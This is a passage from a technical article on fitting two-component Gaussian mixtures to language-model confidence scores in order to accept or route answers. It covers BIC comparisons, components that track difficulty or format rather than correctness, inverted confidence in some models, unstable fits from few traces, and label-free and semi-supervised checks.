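The GSM8K scores clearly don't follow a single Gaussian. On MATH-500, BIC gives no real support for a second component. The published one-component BIC for Qwen is 2398.55, but the AIC implies 2393.55, so one digit is probably a misprint. The corrected value is lower than the two-component BIC of 2395.10, which favors one component. For Gemma, the published BICs differ by 0.03, effectively a tie, and the recalculated values slightly favor one component.

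Astronomers would treat BIC gaps this small as uninformative. *ZTF Early Observations of Type Ia Supernovae III* (2020) counts a model as strongly disfavoured only if its BIC is more than 6 above the best model's. *Cosmic Dragons* (2023) estimated the uncertainty in BIC by resampling the data and found that it tended to be larger than the differences in BIC between models.

The gate still worked well for Gemma on MATH-500, where 98.6% of the answers it accepted were correct. This is further evidence that the gate's success depends on how well the score ranks answers, not on whether the scores form two separate groups.

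### What the components may represent

Even if there are two groups, they may differ in something other than correctness, such as question difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a batch are easy, with 70% of answers right, and half are hard, with 20% right. If the score reflects only difficulty, the higher-scoring component will contain the easy questions. A response with a 0.95 posterior probability of belonging to that component then has a 67.5% chance of being right (0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 20%), and no threshold can raise the accuracy of accepted answers above 70%.

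STEER's behaviour suggests that its components partly reflect difficulty. On OmniMath, a competition test with human difficulty ratings, STEER used the large model more often on harder questions, even when the final solution was correct. That is sensible for a system that allocates computation, but it means the "unconfident" group includes many steps from correct solutions.

The components can also reflect format. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that some of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces contained a short solution followed by repetitive text. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises token-probability confidence without making the answer more reliable. A batch that mixes multiple-choice questions with long proofs could similarly split into one component for each format.

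### When right and wrong scores overlap or swap places

Pathak and colleagues also compared the scores of right and wrong traces directly. They sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open-weight models on six tests, and scored each trace by the average probability of its least probable tokens. Three cases show how much the pattern can vary:

- For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, right and wrong traces had well-separated scores.
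- For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, the two distributions almost coincided.
- For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, wrong traces had the *higher* average confidence.

The next table shows the accuracy of each model's most confident traces, averaged over the six tests. If confidence predicts correctness, accuracy should rise as the filter gets stricter.

| Model | Top 50% of traces | Top 10% of traces |
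|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.7% | 15.1% |

Accuracy fell for three of the nine models, and all three are in the table. A stricter threshold would have done clear harm for Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-Math.

No measure of fit can detect this reversal. The likelihood, AIC and BIC do not depend on which component the developer calls "correct", so they are the same whether the higher component contains right or wrong answers.

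Zhang and Martinez (2025) prove the equivalent result for a related method in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven models judge ten times whether each of 250 answers matched a reference, and fitted a mixture to the number of "yes" verdicts. If a judge says "yes" more often to wrong answers than to right ones, the mixture fits the unlabelled data equally well with the right and wrong groups swapped. The usual assumption that the judge is better than chance then selects the swapped version.

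Their study also shows that a mixture's own error estimates can be misleading. The standard version assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of a "yes", but a judge may accept one wrong answer nearly every time and another almost never. A wrong answer with ten "yes" verdicts looks just like a right one, so the mixture underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value.

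Allowing the chance of a "yes" to vary within each group made the intervals much more reliable. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, about 90% of the intervals contained the true value. Gaussian mixtures of confidence scores use different data, but they depend just as much on the assumed shape of each group.

### Fits from too few scores

A two-Gaussian model has five parameters, which is a lot to estimate from the scores of a few traces. With eight traces per question, a weighted vote among the traces that DistriVoting's mixture kept was right 73.18% of the time, compared with 73.17% when the more confident half was kept. The mixture's advantage was 0.7 points with 16 traces and 2.3 points with 256. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage with fewer traces to the noisy distributions that small samples produce.

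With small samples, maximising the likelihood can also assign one component to a single response and another to everything else. This happens because the likelihood grows without limit as the variance of a component centred on one score shrinks towards zero. Software normally prevents this by setting a minimum variance, but the result may then depend on that minimum.

STEER pools scores across questions, which makes the fit more stable. When Lee and colleagues split MATH-500 into ten groups of 50 questions and fitted each group separately, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.9%, below the 84.4% that the large model scored alone. They describe the method as robust to group size, and the drop is small, at about ten questions.

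### Checking a mixture before using it

Several checks need no labels:

- Plot the posterior over the full range of observed scores. It should rise throughout and reach the target. If it doesn't, try components with equal spreads.
- Refit the mixture on resampled data and from different starting points. If the threshold moves a lot, so will the share of answers it accepts.
- Compare the fit with a single skewed distribution, not just a single Gaussian. If the skewed one fits about as well, there is little reason to believe in two groups.
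- Compare response length, question type and difficulty between the components. If one of these nearly determines which component a response falls into, the mixture is probably sorting by that feature.
- Compare the result with a fixed rule, such as accepting the top 30% of scores. If the two accept nearly the same responses, the mixture adds complexity for no benefit.

A few labels can reveal an inverted score, which none of these checks can detect. If 90% of the answers in the higher-scoring component were correct, a random sample of ten would include five or more errors only 0.2% of the time. Labelling ten answers from each component is often enough to expose a serious inversion.

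Labels can also improve the mixture itself. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, combined a large set of unlabelled scores with as few as 10 or 20 labelled ones. Each labelled score counts only towards the component for its class, whereas an unlabelled score could have come from either. The labels identify which component is which and help to locate both, while the unlabelled scores help to estimate their shapes.

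The method draws many sets of parameters that are consistent with the data and calculates the accuracy of accepted answers under each set. This gives the developer the probability that any given threshold meets the accuracy target, which is more useful than a posterior from a single best fit that may be wrong.

Welinder and colleagues tested this method on pedestrian detectors and on classifiers of handwritten digits and satellite images. With 20 labels, it estimated performance better than using the labels alone in almost all cases. Its estimates were biased for one digit classifier whose scores didn't match the assumed shapes. They also compared several families of distribution on 78 sets of scores, each from a single class, and no family was always among the best three. They suggest trying different combinations of families and keeping the one that best fits the labelled and unlabelled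 scores together.

A few labels can't make up for a weak signal. Zhang and Martinez found that when a judge accepted right and wrong answers at similar rates, adding labels improved the estimate of how many answers were right but didn't help identify which ones. Ten or twenty labels are also too few to verify a 90% target directly. That requires at least 29 accepted answers with no errors, though the check works for any score distribution.
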